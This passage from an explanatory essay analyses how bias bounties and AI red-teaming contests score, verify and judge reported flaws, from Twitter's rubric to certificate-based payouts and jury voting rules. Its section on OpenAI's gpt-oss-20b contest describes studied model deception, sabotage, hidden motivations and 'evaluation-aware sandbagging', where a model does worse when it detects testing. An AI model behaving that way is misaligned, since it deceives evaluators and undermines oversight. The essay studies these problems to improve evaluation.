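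The first is a reputational harm, worth 8 base points by Verő's account of the rubric, and the second is stereotyping, worth 20. Both entries get the values that mattjdavis used for likelihood, justification and clarity, which sum to 3.8. The remaining multipliers are invented. The severe harm gets 1.5 for damage and the mild one gets 1.0. Reaching 2,000 people gets 1.0, and reaching 2 million gets 1.2.

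If the judges add the multipliers, as both entrants did, the severe harm scores 8 × 6.3 ≈ 50 and the mild one scores 20 × 6.0 = 120, so the mild harm ranks higher. If the organiser had made reputational harm worth 20 points as well, the severe harm would have scored 126 and ranked higher, even though the facts of both cases were the same.

The category matters so much because the multipliers vary little, from 1.0 to 1.5 in the two published self-assessments. Five multipliers in that range add up to between 5 and 7.5, so the highest possible total is only 1.5 times the lowest. Stereotyping starts with 2.5 times as many points as reputational harm. If the judges kept to that range and added the multipliers, a purely reputational harm could never outrank stereotyping, even if it ruined many careers.

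### Adding and multiplying

The word "multiplier" suggests that judges should multiply the factors together instead of adding them first. In this example, the winner can depend on which method they use.

| Base points for reputational harm | 8 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, multipliers added | 50 | 113 | 126 |
| Mild harm, multipliers added | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Severe harm, multipliers multiplied | 24 | 55 | 61 |
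| Mild harm, multipliers multiplied | 49 | 49 | 49 |

At 18 points, the mild harm scores higher if the judges add the factors, but the severe harm scores higher if they multiply them. Multiplying gives each factor more influence, so severity can more easily make up for a low base score. Raising the damage multiplier from 1.0 to 1.5 always increases a multiplied score by 50%, but it increases an added score by only about 9% when the other four factors sum to 4.8.

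Adding also lets factors that are supposed to be neutral raise the score. Multiplying by 1.0 would change nothing, but Verő's 1.0 for justification, the lowest multiplier in either assessment, added 63 points to her total. For creativity, mattjdavis claimed no multiplier, on the grounds that the method was standard. A 1.0 there would have added another 15 points, or 16% of the score.

If a rubric adds severity to reach, an extra point of severity adds the same amount to the score whether the flaw affects ten people or ten million, and a terrible harm that affects nobody still scores well. If the rubric multiplies them, severity counts for more when more people are affected, and a zero for either factor makes the whole score zero.

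However, multiplying scores makes sense only if they are proportional to what they measure, so that a damage score of 1.5 means one and a half times as bad as 1.0. Judges can usually say that losing a job is worse than appearing in an unflatteringly cropped photo, but few would claim to know whether it is 50% worse or 50 times worse. Their severity ratings are closer to a ranking, which gives the order of the harms but not the size of the gaps between them.

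The actual headcounts, two million and 2,000, differ by a factor of 1,000. If total harm is severity times people, the courthouse crops are the worse problem only if they do more than 1,000 times as much damage to each person. Some people accept this reasoning, while others reject it because it implies that enough minor annoyances can outweigh any number of ruined lives. The invented multipliers reduce the thousandfold difference in reach to a difference of 20%, which no particular view about harm supports.

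An organiser can run a contest without a complete moral theory, but it should check what its weights imply for a few pairs of cases like this one and change the weights if the results look wrong.

### The Algorithmic Justice League's criticisms

The Algorithmic Justice League watched the contest closely. Its director of research and design, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told Tech Brew that it was good to see the rubric award points for explaining how a bias would harm communities, and extra points for analyses that covered more than one marginalised group. But Costanza-Chock, who is trans, objected to the multiplier for affected users because it discouraged people from studying small groups, such as trans people, that often suffer the worst harms.

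These two features of the rubric also work against each other. Each axis of identity an entrant adds makes the group smaller. A study of older Black women would earn more points for damage than a study of older people in general, but possibly fewer for affected users.

The size of the penalty depends on whether the multipliers are added or multiplied. Suppose the smallest groups received a multiplier of 1.0, which is also an invented figure. If Verő's finding had affected such a group instead of all users, her total would have fallen by 5% with addition and by 23% with multiplication. The penalty didn't deter everyone. HALT AI won second prize partly for its work on wheelchair users, and Hi-Network mentions entries about veterans and religious groups. But nobody knows how many people read the rubric and then chose to study a larger group or didn't enter.

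The League's full report on algorithmic bounties, as summarised by Kucenko and colleagues, also criticised the scoring because Twitter hadn't clearly defined important terms, properly justified the weights or published the winners' scores. The League saw not publishing the scores as a missed opportunity, because other organisers would be less likely to adopt a rubric they had never seen in use. It also noted that Twitter paid nothing to the people who had first raised the problem and had done similar work before any rubric existed.

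Better definitions would be the easiest fix. The organiser could give an example of each category and state whether categories can overlap. This alone would have removed most of the difference between the two self-assessments.

An organiser could stop penalising small groups by scoring the share of a group that a flaw affects instead of the number of people. A finding that a model crops 60% of wheelchair users out of group photos would then score highly, even though wheelchair users are a small group. Entrants might define groups so narrowly that the share reaches 100%, so the rules would need to set a minimum sample size and require entrants to justify their choice of group.

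It would also help to score the damage, reach and likelihood of a harm separately from the justification, clarity and creativity of the entry. A combined total is defensible for awarding a prize, but a developer who used it to decide what to fix would put a polished report about a small problem ahead of a rough report about a serious one. Rough reports can be valuable. Kulynych told The Next Web that his own winning entry had plenty of limitations because there hadn't been enough time for rigour. He thought this was good, since companies could learn of harms early instead of waiting years for proof.

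Finally, organisers could publish the scores and recalculate the ranking with slightly different weights. If raising or lowering any weight by a quarter changes the winner, the top entries are effectively tied and could share the prize. This would identify near-ties but not badly chosen weights. In the courthouse example, raising reputational harm from 8 points to 10 leaves the severe harm at 63, still far below 120.

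### Contests that avoid the comparison

Later organisers have found ways to compare different kinds of harm less often. Humane Intelligence, which Chowdhury went on to lead, divided its first bias bounty, in 2024, into nine contests, with separate prizes for factuality, bias and misdirection (answers that mislead the user) at each of three levels of difficulty. Political misinformation and racial stereotypes never competed for the same prize, so nobody had to decide which was worse.

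At the beginner level, which paid winners $800, entrants looked for gaps in a dataset, proposed new categories of data to fill them, and wrote five prompts per category that would produce harmful outputs. Staff graded them on the number of violations and the diversity of the prompts. At the intermediate level, which paid $1,000, entrants generated synthetic data, and the grading used the percentage of attempts that succeeded instead of the number of violations. At the advanced level, which paid $1,500, entrants built a model to predict which prompts would cause a violation, and the organisers tested it on data withheld from them. The winners included engineers, data scientists, a mathematician and someone with a background in technology policy.

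Counting violations is simpler than weighting them, but it gives every violation the same weight. If all five of one entrant's prompts produce mildly insulting stereotypes, and three of another's five produce false claims that real people committed crimes, the first entrant wins. A score for diversity doesn't correct this, since five mild insults can differ from each other as much as three serious accusations do. Separate prizes for each category of harm remove comparisons between categories, but violations within a category still have to be compared.

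In the US Defense Department's two-stage contest, also in 2024, entrants submitted discriminatory answers relevant to the department's work. Everyone who passed the qualification stage was due $250, and the top three received $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000. That left enough in the $24,000 pool to pay 32 qualifiers. For the flat payment, judges only have to decide whether an entry is good enough, which is much easier than ranking entries.

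The department's rubric for the larger prizes is harder to assess. The department published it in a brief, but Kucenko and colleagues couldn't open the document during their survey. Keith Hoodlet's winning entry showed discrimination against pregnant women as well as the model's assumption about superior officers. Without the rubric, outsiders can't tell how much each finding contributed to his prize, or whether an entry with only the first finding would have beaten one with only the second.

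Bugcrowd, the platform that helped run that contest, sells a private version to companies. It has its own severity ratings for bias and pays more for more severe findings, but the customer sets the severity scores with Bugcrowd's guidance. An employer might therefore give a low score to the kind of bias that would be expensive to fix.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which opened in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It instead set a minimum standard for each of several criteria, including the strength of the trend and the importance of the task. An entry had to meet every standard for a given level of prize, so a dramatic result on a trivial task couldn't win the top award. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes and no first or second prizes. Researchers later tried the winning tasks on a larger model and found that performance recovered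 on several of them, so judges could use the criteria to identify a real trend in the models of the time, but not to predict whether it would last.

### When the harm itself is in dispute

In August 2025 OpenAI launched a much larger contest on the data science platform Kaggle to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 5,900 participants, and Holistic AI, one of the winners, counts more than 600 competing teams. Each of the ten winning entries earned $50,000.

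Equal prizes avoided some of the problems of Twitter's ranking because the judges didn't have to rank the winners against each other. They still had to separate tenth place from eleventh, a difference of $50,000.

Infosecurity Magazine lists the criteria as severity of harm, breadth of harm, novelty and reproducibility. Reproducibility was probably the easiest to judge, since everyone could run the same fixed copy of the model. Novelty has little to do with how bad a flaw is. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the contest sought problems nobody had identified before. An entry proving that a known problem was far worse than anyone had thought might have scored poorly, even though that could be exactly what a developer needs to know.

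The targets in OpenAI's contest included deception, sabotage and hidden motivations. Its judges had to decide whether a flaw had occurred at all, which Twitter's judges mostly didn't. Everyone could see that a crop had removed a person in a wheelchair, and the argument was about how much it mattered. In OpenAI's contest, deception meant that a model knowingly produces falsehoods to achieve a goal. A transcript can show that an answer is false, and repeated tests can show that the model gives it reliably, but neither establishes that the model "knew" the truth or had a goal. Hidden motivations are even harder to establish, because they require evidence that the model's internal goals differ from the ones its developers trained it to pursue.

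Severity scores can't resolve a disagreement about what kind of flaw occurred. Suppose two judges agree that deliberate deception deserves 9 out of 10 and an honest mistake deserves 2. If they disagree about which one they are looking at, averaging their scores gives 5.5, which is wrong on either interpretation.

For example, ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports an honourable mention for work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model performs worse when a prompt suggests that someone is testing it. The judges called the work particularly interesting. The entrant documented an inconsistency in the model's behaviour, which others can confirm by running the model. Showing that the model held back on purpose, rather than merely reacting to different wording, would need different evidence.

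An organiser could pay for evidence that a model behaves inconsistently, without requiring entrants to show why. The rules might require a drop of at least 20 percentage points across at least 200 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a test. Judges could then verify an entry without agreeing on what the model intended. The organiser could offer a separate prize for evidence about the cause.

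## Can a formula replace the judges?

If a bounty pays only for differences that anyone can measure, software could in principle judge the submissions. In 2022 Globus-Harris and colleagues worked out how to run a bias bounty this way. The software uses data that submitters can't see to decide whether each submission is valid, calculate its payout and repair the model. But this works only for a narrow definition of a flaw, under which a model is flawed only if somebody can make it more accurate for some group of people.

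### What a submitter hands in

A submission has two parts. One is a rule, g, that picks out a group, such as "women over 50" or "applicants with a gap in their employment". The other is a model, h, that makes better predictions than the current model for people in that group. It doesn't matter how badly h does on everyone else.

The organiser needs both the rule that defines the group and the better model. Without a rule, submitters could cherry-pick people the model got wrong, which they could do with any model because every model makes mistakes. A rule also covers people the submitter has never seen, so the organiser can use the holdout set (data kept from submitters) to test whether the model does badly on that group. The better model shows that improvement is possible. A face recognition system will do badly on blurry photos, but Globus-Harris and colleagues see no point in paying someone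 to report this if no model could do better.

Training a model is a lot to ask of someone who has only noticed a problem, so Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest an interface where people could mark bad predictions and software would produce g and h for them.

A submission's success depends on μ, the group's share of the population, and Δ, the amount by which h lowers the group's average error. For yes-or-no predictions, the average error is the share of the group that the model gets wrong. If both μ and Δ are above zero, the pair (g, h) is a certificate of sub-optimality, which proves that the current model could be better. The software accepts the submission if μ times Δ reaches a threshold, ε, that the organiser set in advance.

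Suppose the threshold is 0.005.

| Group's share (μ) | Error before | Error after | Improvement (Δ) | μΔ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.01 | Accepted |
| 0.5% | 70% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.0025 | Rejected |

In a population of 100,000, the improvement for the 10% group corrects 1,000 predictions and the improvement for the 0.5% group corrects 250. The software therefore rejects the second, although it would help each person in its group five times as much on average. Like Twitter's multiplier for affected users, the formula favours large groups. At this threshold, a 0.5% group could qualify only if the current model were wrong about every member and h were right about all of them.

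### How the software repairs the model

After accepting a submission, the software first checks whether a person is in group g, and uses h if they are and the old model if they aren't. Each later accepted submission adds another check ahead of the previous ones. The model becomes a list of groups, each with its own model, with the original model at the end for anyone who isn't in any of them.

The update changes nothing for people outside the group. For people inside it, who make up a share μ of the population, the average error falls by Δ. The overall error therefore falls by μΔ, or by at least that much if μ and Δ are minimum estimates. If the model was wrong about 25% of people, the update for the 10% group lowers this to 24%.

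If each update lowers the error by at least ε, the number of updates can't exceed the starting error divided by ε, because error can't go below zero. With a starting error of 0.25 and a threshold ε of 0.005, the limit is 50 updates. The starting error can't exceed 1, so the limit is never higher than 1/ε, or 200 for this threshold.

This program can't go on paying forever, because every repair lowers the same number, whereas the fraud-detection company's repairs under one fairness metric led to new reports under another. The process ends with either the Bayes optimal model, which makes the best possible predictions from the available information, or a model that nobody has found a way to improve by enough to qualify. An organiser can't tell which it has, because the participants may have run out of ideas.

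### When groups overlap

Suppose the software accepts a better model for young applicants and later accepts one for women. Young women belong to both groups, and since the newest question comes first, they get the women's model. If that model is worse for them than the model for young applicants, the error for all young applicants may go up, even though the overall error has gone down.

To prevent this, the software keeps every earlier version of the model. After each update, it checks whether an earlier version was better for any group from a previously accepted submission. If the difference passes the threshold, it adds a repair that sends members of that group back to the earlier version. It then checks again, because one repair can create the need for another. Repairs also lower the overall error, so they count towards the same limit on updates.

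Globus-Harris and colleagues tested this on US census data and found that repairs were often needed. Even with this protection, a group's error can end up above its previous best by as much as ε/μ, where ε is the threshold and μ is the group's share of the population. With a threshold of 0.005, that is 5 percentage points for a group with 10% of the population and 25 points for one with 2%. Groups that nobody has submitted get no protection. In a test that predicted incomes in Oregon, the error for Native people rose considerably after the software accepted updates for young and middle-aged people.

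The order of submissions can also matter. In a test on employment in New York, Globus-Harris and colleagues introduced the same 11 demographic groups in two different orders. The two final models differed by only 0.04 percentage points in overall error, but by 6.5 points in error for Black people. The researchers describe the results as quite similar, which is fair for the overall error. But a 6.5-point gap for one racial group, caused only by the order of submissions, seems large for a bias bounty.

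### A limit on total payments

If the organiser pays in proportion to μΔ, it can also cap its costs in advance. Suppose it pays $1,000 for each percentage point a submission takes off the overall error. The improvement for the 10% group then earns $1,000. If the model starts with an error of 25%, the total payout can't exceed about $25,000 however many people take part, because there are only 25 points to remove. The cap is approximate because the organiser measures improvements on a sample.

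Proportional payment also gives submitters no reason to split an improvement into several smaller ones, since the pieces would earn the same total. However, it pays little for improvements that affect small groups. Even without a threshold, cutting the error from 40% to 20% for a group that makes up 0.5% of the population would earn $100.

An organiser could instead pay a flat fee for each accepted submission. The total cost would still be capped, because the number of updates is limited. At $500 each, 50 updates would cost $25,000. Small groups that reached the threshold would earn as much as large ones, but submitters would have a reason to split their improvements into several submissions.

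### Testing thousands of submissions on the same data

A holdout set becomes less reliable as people learn from its results. Someone could submit thousands of slightly different models, keep the changes that scored well and combine them. The final model might do very well on the holdout set because it fits the quirks of that sample, yet do no better than the old model on new people. Collecting fresh data for every submission would solve this but would usually cost too much.

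The software that Globus-Harris and colleagues propose limits what submitters can learn by showing them only whether it accepted a submission, not the score. It accepts a submission if μΔ on the holdout set is at least three-quarters of ε. Because the measurement isn't exact, the true μΔ of an accepted submission may be only half of ε, which raises the limit on acceptances to 2/ε. If ε is 0.05, the software can accept at most 40 submissions, even if it receives 10,000.

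With so few acceptances, the number of possible sequences of "accepted" and "rejected" is limited. Submitters can learn about the holdout set only through that sequence, so the number of different submissions they could base on it is limited too. If the holdout set is big enough to measure all of those submissions accurately, the software will accept every submission worth at least ε and reject every one worth less than ε/2, however cunning the submitters are, except with some small probability δ.

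For a program that receives up to U submissions, the number of examples needed is

n = 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

With ε = 0.05, 10,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 6.7 million examples. The next table shows how the figure changes. Its last column applies the same kind of calculation to a simpler contest, in which everyone submits before learning any results and the software compares each submission with the starting model.

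| ε | Submissions | Examples needed if submitters see results as they go | Examples needed if all submissions come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 6.7 million | 165,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 9.1 million | 224,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 838 million | 4.1 million |

A hundred times as many submissions need only about a third more data, so one holdout set can serve a program for a very long time. Detecting small improvements takes far more data. An ε of 0.05 is too high to catch the 10% group whose error fell from 30% to 20%, because the group's share multiplied by its drop in error is only 0.01. To guarantee catching it, an organiser would need 838 million examples, more than twice the population of the United States.

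Globus-Harris and colleagues note that more sophisticated techniques, which add random noise to the checks, would reduce the number of examples required by a factor of √(1/ε). At ε = 0.05 this factor is about 4.5, which leaves roughly 1.5 million examples. Holding the bounty in a few sealed rounds would reduce the number much more, although participants couldn't build on each other's work within a round.

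An organiser could also accept a weaker guarantee and use a smaller holdout set than the formula requires. The formula covers the worst case, in which submitters exploit every answer as effectively as possible, and most won't. The organiser can keep a separate test set that plays no part in accepting submissions, which will detect overfitting but not prevent it. If the improvements don't show up in the test set, the submitters have probably overfitted to the holdout set.

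### What happened when students tried it

In spring 2022, 83 students in an ethical algorithms class at the University of Pennsylvania tried a simplified version. They worked in 36 teams, each improving its own copy of a model that made predictions from census data. To save time, Globus-Harris and colleagues left out the holdout protection and showed students the error on the holdout set whether or not the software accepted an update. The trial therefore shows how people look for improvements but not whether the protection works.

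Nearly all the most successful teams combined their own ideas about which groups to examine with automated searches, and they did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone. One of the best teams had 15 updates accepted, which reduced its model's overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. These are four of those updates.

| Update | Group | Share of population | Group's error before and after | Overall error afterwards |
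|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 52.4% | 28.7% → 17.3% | 22.0% |
| 2 | Women | 47.6% | 27.2% → 16.6% | 17.0% |
| 4 | People over 30 working unpaid in a family business | 0.2% | 22.6% → 14.5% | 16.9% |
| 15 | People selected by a classifier trained on the model's errors | 0.1% | 56.0% → 32.0% | 16.7% |

Under proportional payment, the updates for men and women would have earned 97% of the team's money, though they reveal almost nothing about bias. Together the two groups include everyone in the data, so the team had replaced a weak model with two better ones. The update for unpaid family workers is much closer to what a bias bounty is meant to find, but it would have earned about 0.15% of the total. An organiser should start with the best model it can train, or it will spend most of its budget on ordinary engineering.

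*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment in 2023, in which 139 students in 45 teams spent just over a month predicting the incomes of people in the southern US. This time all the teams worked on one shared model, which started with a fairly low error. Every submission also went to the team's own separate model, so that teams could keep making progress and earning marks after improvements to the shared model became hard to find.

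The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, each consisting of a group and a model. One team automated its search and submitted 3,137 of them, creating a long queue that accidentally blocked everyone else. The software accepted 20 updates to the shared model, from 11 teams. The shared model's final error on the test data was 17,010.49, compared with 17,012.32 for the best team's own model. The students' instructions gave the measure as root mean squared error, so these figures are probably dollars of annual income.

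Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that the shared model could beat every team only because it combined work from several of them. But on new data it beat the runner-up by less than $2, or about 0.01%. Its lead over that team had been about $48 on the validation data, which the software used to decide which updates to accept. A drop like this would be expected if some of the accepted updates had fitted quirks of the validation set, which contained about 73,000 people, far fewer than the worst-case formula would require.

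Human judgement again seemed to help. If we exclude the team that automated everything, the software accepted 25.8% of the updates that students designed by hand and 13.6% of the automated ones. But the students often looked for errors in the wrong groups. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96% of the time, and when they used race, they often chose Black people. Many explained that these groups face discrimination in pay. That may be true, but the model can still predict their pay well. If women in the data earn less than men, a model can learn this and predict their lower incomes accurately.

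All 95 submissions that tried to define a group by hearing loss selected people without it. The students may have misread the census codes, which use 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no". Another 42 submissions used complicated combinations of conditions that turned out to include everybody.

Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend limiting daily submissions to prevent long queues, reduce overfitting and encourage people to check their work. They also advise testing several acceptance thresholds with trusted users before opening. When they reran the competition, a higher threshold produced a worse final model and a lower one led to overfitting.

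Their other main suggestion is to raise rewards as the competition goes on, because one team made the first seven updates to the shared model and later teams had to work harder for smaller gains. This would raise the cap on payments but not remove it. If the rate per percentage point can at most triple, the maximum bill triples.

Neither trial paid anyone, and students risked their marks if they cheated. No one yet knows how people would behave with thousands of dollars at stake. None of the five bias bounties in the survey by Kucenko and colleagues paid for certificates.

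### Scoring accuracy and disparity together

The Bias Buccaneers contest of 2022 also relied on measurement but used it differently. Entrants used 15,000 synthetic faces, some of them labelled, to build their models of skin tone, gender and age. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the rubric had four criteria:

- how accurate the model was on each attribute
- how much its accuracy varied between classes, such as different skin tones
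- how random its labels were for noisy images
- how efficiently the code ran.

The prizes were $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000 for the top three entries, and another $4,000 for the best model trained without labels.

Scoring disparity directly has the advantage of penalizing an entrant whose model works much better on light skin than on dark skin, even if nobody knows how to improve it for dark skin. Under the certificate framework, a person who reported this gap would earn nothing until someone found a better model.

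But a combined score can reward a model that is worse for some people and better for no one. Suppose one model is right about 90% of light-skinned faces and 80% of dark-skinned faces, and another is right about 80% of both. If the two groups are the same size and the score is average accuracy minus the gap, the first model scores 85 − 10 = 75 and the second wins with 80. A different weight on the gap could reverse the result, so the organiser still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for equality. A certificate avoids this choice by paying only when a group's error falls.

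A face recognition contest two years earlier used ranks to avoid choosing a weight for the size of the gap. *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (2020) averaged each entry's rank for accuracy with its ranks on two measures of bias. During the development phase, the most accurate entry ranked third and seventh for bias, giving it an average rank of 3.67. The leading entry ranked third for accuracy, and first and third for bias, for an average of 2.33. Both were more than 99.9% accurate, so the bias measures worked mainly as a tiebreaker. With ranks, however, a tiny difference in accuracy can count for as much as a large difference in bias.

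It is hard to say how well the Bias Buccaneers' scoring worked. OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*, a profile written by the organisers while the contest was running, mentions tentative commitments for at least two more bounties in 2023 and plans for follow-up briefings. Kucenko and colleagues found no results, further contests or announced winners, and couldn't open the group's website.

### What the formula takes for granted

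Certificates settle disputes about whether a submission improves the model if everyone accepts the data and the measure of error. The hiring company's bounty shows how much they leave unsettled.

The submitter had complained that the model missed 28% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. But when every mistake is counted, the model is more accurate for women. Among the 400 men, it missed 40 who were qualified and put 40 unqualified ones above the cut-off, an error rate of 20%. Among the 400 women, it missed 28 who were qualified and put 18 unqualified ones above the cut-off, an error rate of 11.5%. The software wouldn't pay her for either gap, because she would need to supply a more accurate model.

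The formula might even reward someone for worsening the problem she complained about. Suppose a new model for women rejects 32 qualified applicants instead of 28 but passes only 4 unqualified ones instead of 18. The total number of mistakes falls from 46 to 36. Women are half the applicants, so μΔ is 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125. That is well above a threshold of 0.005, so the company would have to pay for the model even though it rejects more qualified women.

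The framework allows the organiser to fix this problem by giving different mistakes different weights. If wrongly passing someone counts a quarter as much as missing a qualified applicant, the women's weighted total rises from 32.5 to 33, and the software rejects the submission. But someone has to choose the weights, just as they would have to choose between conflicting fairness metrics.

Biased labels cause a deeper problem, because the software can then reward submitters for copying the bias more accurately. In the earlier example, a second panel of recruiters might have judged 20 more of the women below the cut-off to be qualified. If the holdout set uses the first panel's ratings, a model that put those 20 women through would appear to make 20 new mistakes.

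Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find only problems that show up in the data the organiser already has. The model may look accurate for a group because the data include only the group's most typical members. Or it may do badly because nobody collected the information needed to predict that group's outcomes. A submitter who gathers better data can't easily prove that the model has a problem, since the organiser has no holdout set for the new data. Still, if many people try and fail to improve the model for a group, this suggests that the organiser needs better data about that group.

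An organiser could use certificates for errors when everyone agrees on how to measure them, and leave other complaints to human judges. Zindi's contest on map data did something like this, with a separate prize for a bias that the scoring had missed.

Taking people out of the process would be harder for chatbots. In principle, the group could be a class of prompts, such as questions about medication from people who write in Swahili, and the error could be the share of harmful or useless answers. The software would send those prompts to the submitter's model whenever that model had a lower error. In hiring, recruiters can rate each applicant once and reuse the ratings for any number of submissions, but every new chatbot writes new answers that someone has to rate. Testing 10,000 submissions on 1,000 prompts each would produce 10 million answers. The organiser would almost certainly need an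 automated judge, and submitters could then earn money by finding answers that the judge wrongly rates as safe.

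## Who should decide disputed reports, and by what rule?

Software can settle some reports, but people decide most disputes about harm or fairness. Resolving a disputed report usually involves several tasks. In the hiring company's case, someone has to check whether the 800 applications produce the numbers the submitter gave, decide whether an 8-point gap in miss rates is unfair, set the payment, and get the model changed. A statistician can check the numbers but has no special authority to decide what is unfair. Only the company's engineers can change the model, and they work for the party that would have to pay.

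### Four possible judges

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Cost | Power to order a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Know the system and its logs, but may not recognise harm to groups they don't belong to | Low, since their employer pays the bounty | Low, since they are already on the payroll | High |
| Independent experts | Strong in their own field, weaker on the system | Fairly high, if the developer doesn't choose them | High | None, unless the developer agrees to be bound |
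| Bounty platform | Good at checking evidence, but mostly from a security background | Mixed, since the developer is the customer | Moderate | Little |
| Affected community | Best placed to recognise insults and stereotypes aimed at it | High, though members may have a stake in the result | High, since someone must recruit, pay and protect them | None, unless the developer agrees to be bound |

Kucenko and colleagues surveyed five bias bounties. In two, the organisers handled submissions themselves; in another two, they shared the work with a security platform; and the fifth was a platform's own service. No affected community ran any of the five. Other contests have used mixed judging panels, such as the DEF CON panel, which combined the model's developer with an outside research institute.

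An organiser could also have a platform check the evidence and a panel that includes members of the affected group decide whether the behaviour is a flaw. The rules could then require the developer to say in writing, within perhaps 30 days, what it will change or why it won't. This would make a refusal visible, though the panel would still have no power over the model.

Judges' independence depends on the rules they work under as well as on who employs them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest to fool image classifiers. Members of its review board could not win prizes, and they had to stand aside when the board discussed work by recent co-authors, colleagues, or their advisers and students. A bounty could adopt these rules and also pay judges the same fee whatever they decide.

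### The case for community ownership

In 2022 the organisation Queer in AI ran a workshop on bias bounties at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in AI. Some of the workshop's organisers had entered Twitter's contest and thought the rubric missed common harms to queer people. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes how nine teams of about three to five people criticised and redesigned bias bounties in two three-hour sessions.

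All nine teams described harms to queer people, and six discussed the risks of using AI systems or taking part in a bounty. People who report their own experience may reveal their sexuality to strangers, and people who search for abuse have to read a lot of it. Five teams discussed who controls these systems and bounties. One of them asked whether companies should use algorithms in hiring at all, a question that a company's own bounty gives nobody a chance to raise. A participant also objected to any single scale of severity, because people disagree about which harms are serious, and gave the example of child protection staff who believe they are doing good when they take children from marginalised families.

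Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. Those communities would decide what counts as harm, who judges it, and whether a bounty is appropriate for a given system. The researchers argue that community ownership would align the judges' incentives with the interests of the people the bounty is meant to help, increase trust, and direct attention to groups too small to matter in a broad audit. One team suggested that technology companies could provide the tools but not govern the bounty, and that local youth centres could look after the data.

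The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than its wording implies. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives, though the others may have run out of time. The participants were conference attendees with enough technical knowledge to scrutinise AI systems, and Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that people outside this group may think differently.

There are also practical objections, several of which Dennler and colleagues raise themselves:

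- **Access.** A community may have to test a closed system from outside, and its developer may detect the testing and block it.
- **Money.** Marginalised communities rarely have a company's resources, and outside funders have goals of their own. Dennler and colleagues suggest treating the work as mutual aid, but this would mean asking the people already harmed to work for little or nothing.
- **Adoption.** Kucenko and colleagues note that companies may see even shared design as an extra burden, and few run bias bounties as it is. They recommend case studies to find out whether shared design can work.
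- **Representation.** Communities disagree internally. One workshop team noted that some queer people find it affirming to link their identity to a recognised gender category, while others find such categories oppressive. Somebody would have to choose which of them sit on the panel.

Ownership also doesn't give a community the power to order a repair. Some participants wanted the right to veto a system, but a company would have to grant that by contract or a legislature by law. A company could more easily agree to hand over the prize money in advance and to publish the panel's decisions. The community would then control the definition of a flaw and the verdict, and the company could not save money by disagreeing.

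### Six votes to four

Even a well-chosen panel needs a rule for combining its votes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a farewell speech for a colleague from a small ethnic minority, and the speech praises her people's natural gift for looking after other people's homes. Of the ten raters who judge it, the six from outside the minority see a clumsy but harmless compliment, while the four who belong to it all see a demeaning stereotype.

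| Rule for accepting the report | Verdict | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all raters see harm | Rejected (4 of 10) | Missing harm that only a minority recognises |
| All raters see harm | Rejected (4 of 10) | Missing nearly every disputed harm |
| More than half of the raters in every group see harm | Rejected (4 of 4, but 0 of 6) | Letting any one group block a valid report |
| More than half of the raters in at least one group see harm | Accepted (4 of 4) | Paying on the word of a few mistaken people |
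| A weighted majority sees harm, with the minority's votes worth 60% of the total | Accepted (60%) | Deciding cases through the choice of weights |

Under a simple majority, the verdict depends on who is on the panel. If six of the ten raters had belonged to the minority, the report would have passed without anyone changing their mind. The unanimity rule can also be reversed, so that the organiser rejects a report only if no rater sees harm, but then one careless rater could make the organiser pay.

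A threshold within each group protects small groups, but it lets a few raters decide. Suppose each rater has an independent 10% chance of seeing harm in a harmless output. A majority of a ten-person panel will make that mistake about once in 7,000 cases. At least three of four raters will make it about once in 270 cases, and at least two of four about once in 19. If any of five four-person groups can accept a report with two votes, the panel will wrongly accept 24% of harmless outputs. Requiring three votes reduces this to under 2%.

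*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to state the weights openly. Its software learns how each person who labelled a dataset tends to vote. The user then allocates the seats on a jury, for example six men and six women, and the software predicts the verdicts of many such juries on a new comment. When 18 online moderators chose juries for judging toxic comments, they gave non-binary people about 31 times as much representation as the original dataset had, and non-white people almost three times as much. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications.

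These jurors are predictions, so a bounty shouldn't let them decide who gets paid, but an organiser could allocate seats to real people in the same way. In the example, the members of each group agree with each other, so the report passes whenever the minority holds more than half the seats, as it does with 7 of 12 but not with 5. Gordon and colleagues' software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. An organiser could publish that change with each verdict to show which decisions depended on one or two seats.

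The best rule depends on the kind of report. When the alleged flaw is an insult to a particular group, there is a good case for letting a clear majority of that group's raters decide, provided the group has more than four raters. When the question is whether instructions for making a poison would work, the raters need to know chemistry, and their ethnicity is irrelevant. Most disputes also don't divide clearly by group, since raters' demographic traits usually explain only a small part of their disagreement.

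### Three procedures in practice

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that required checkers to be unanimous. Attackers would submit a picture that was obviously a bird or a bicycle but that a model confidently mislabelled. At least three people would check each picture, and one uncertain answer would disqualify it. A checker could say that a picture definitely showed a bird only if they were also confident that no other checker would say it didn't.

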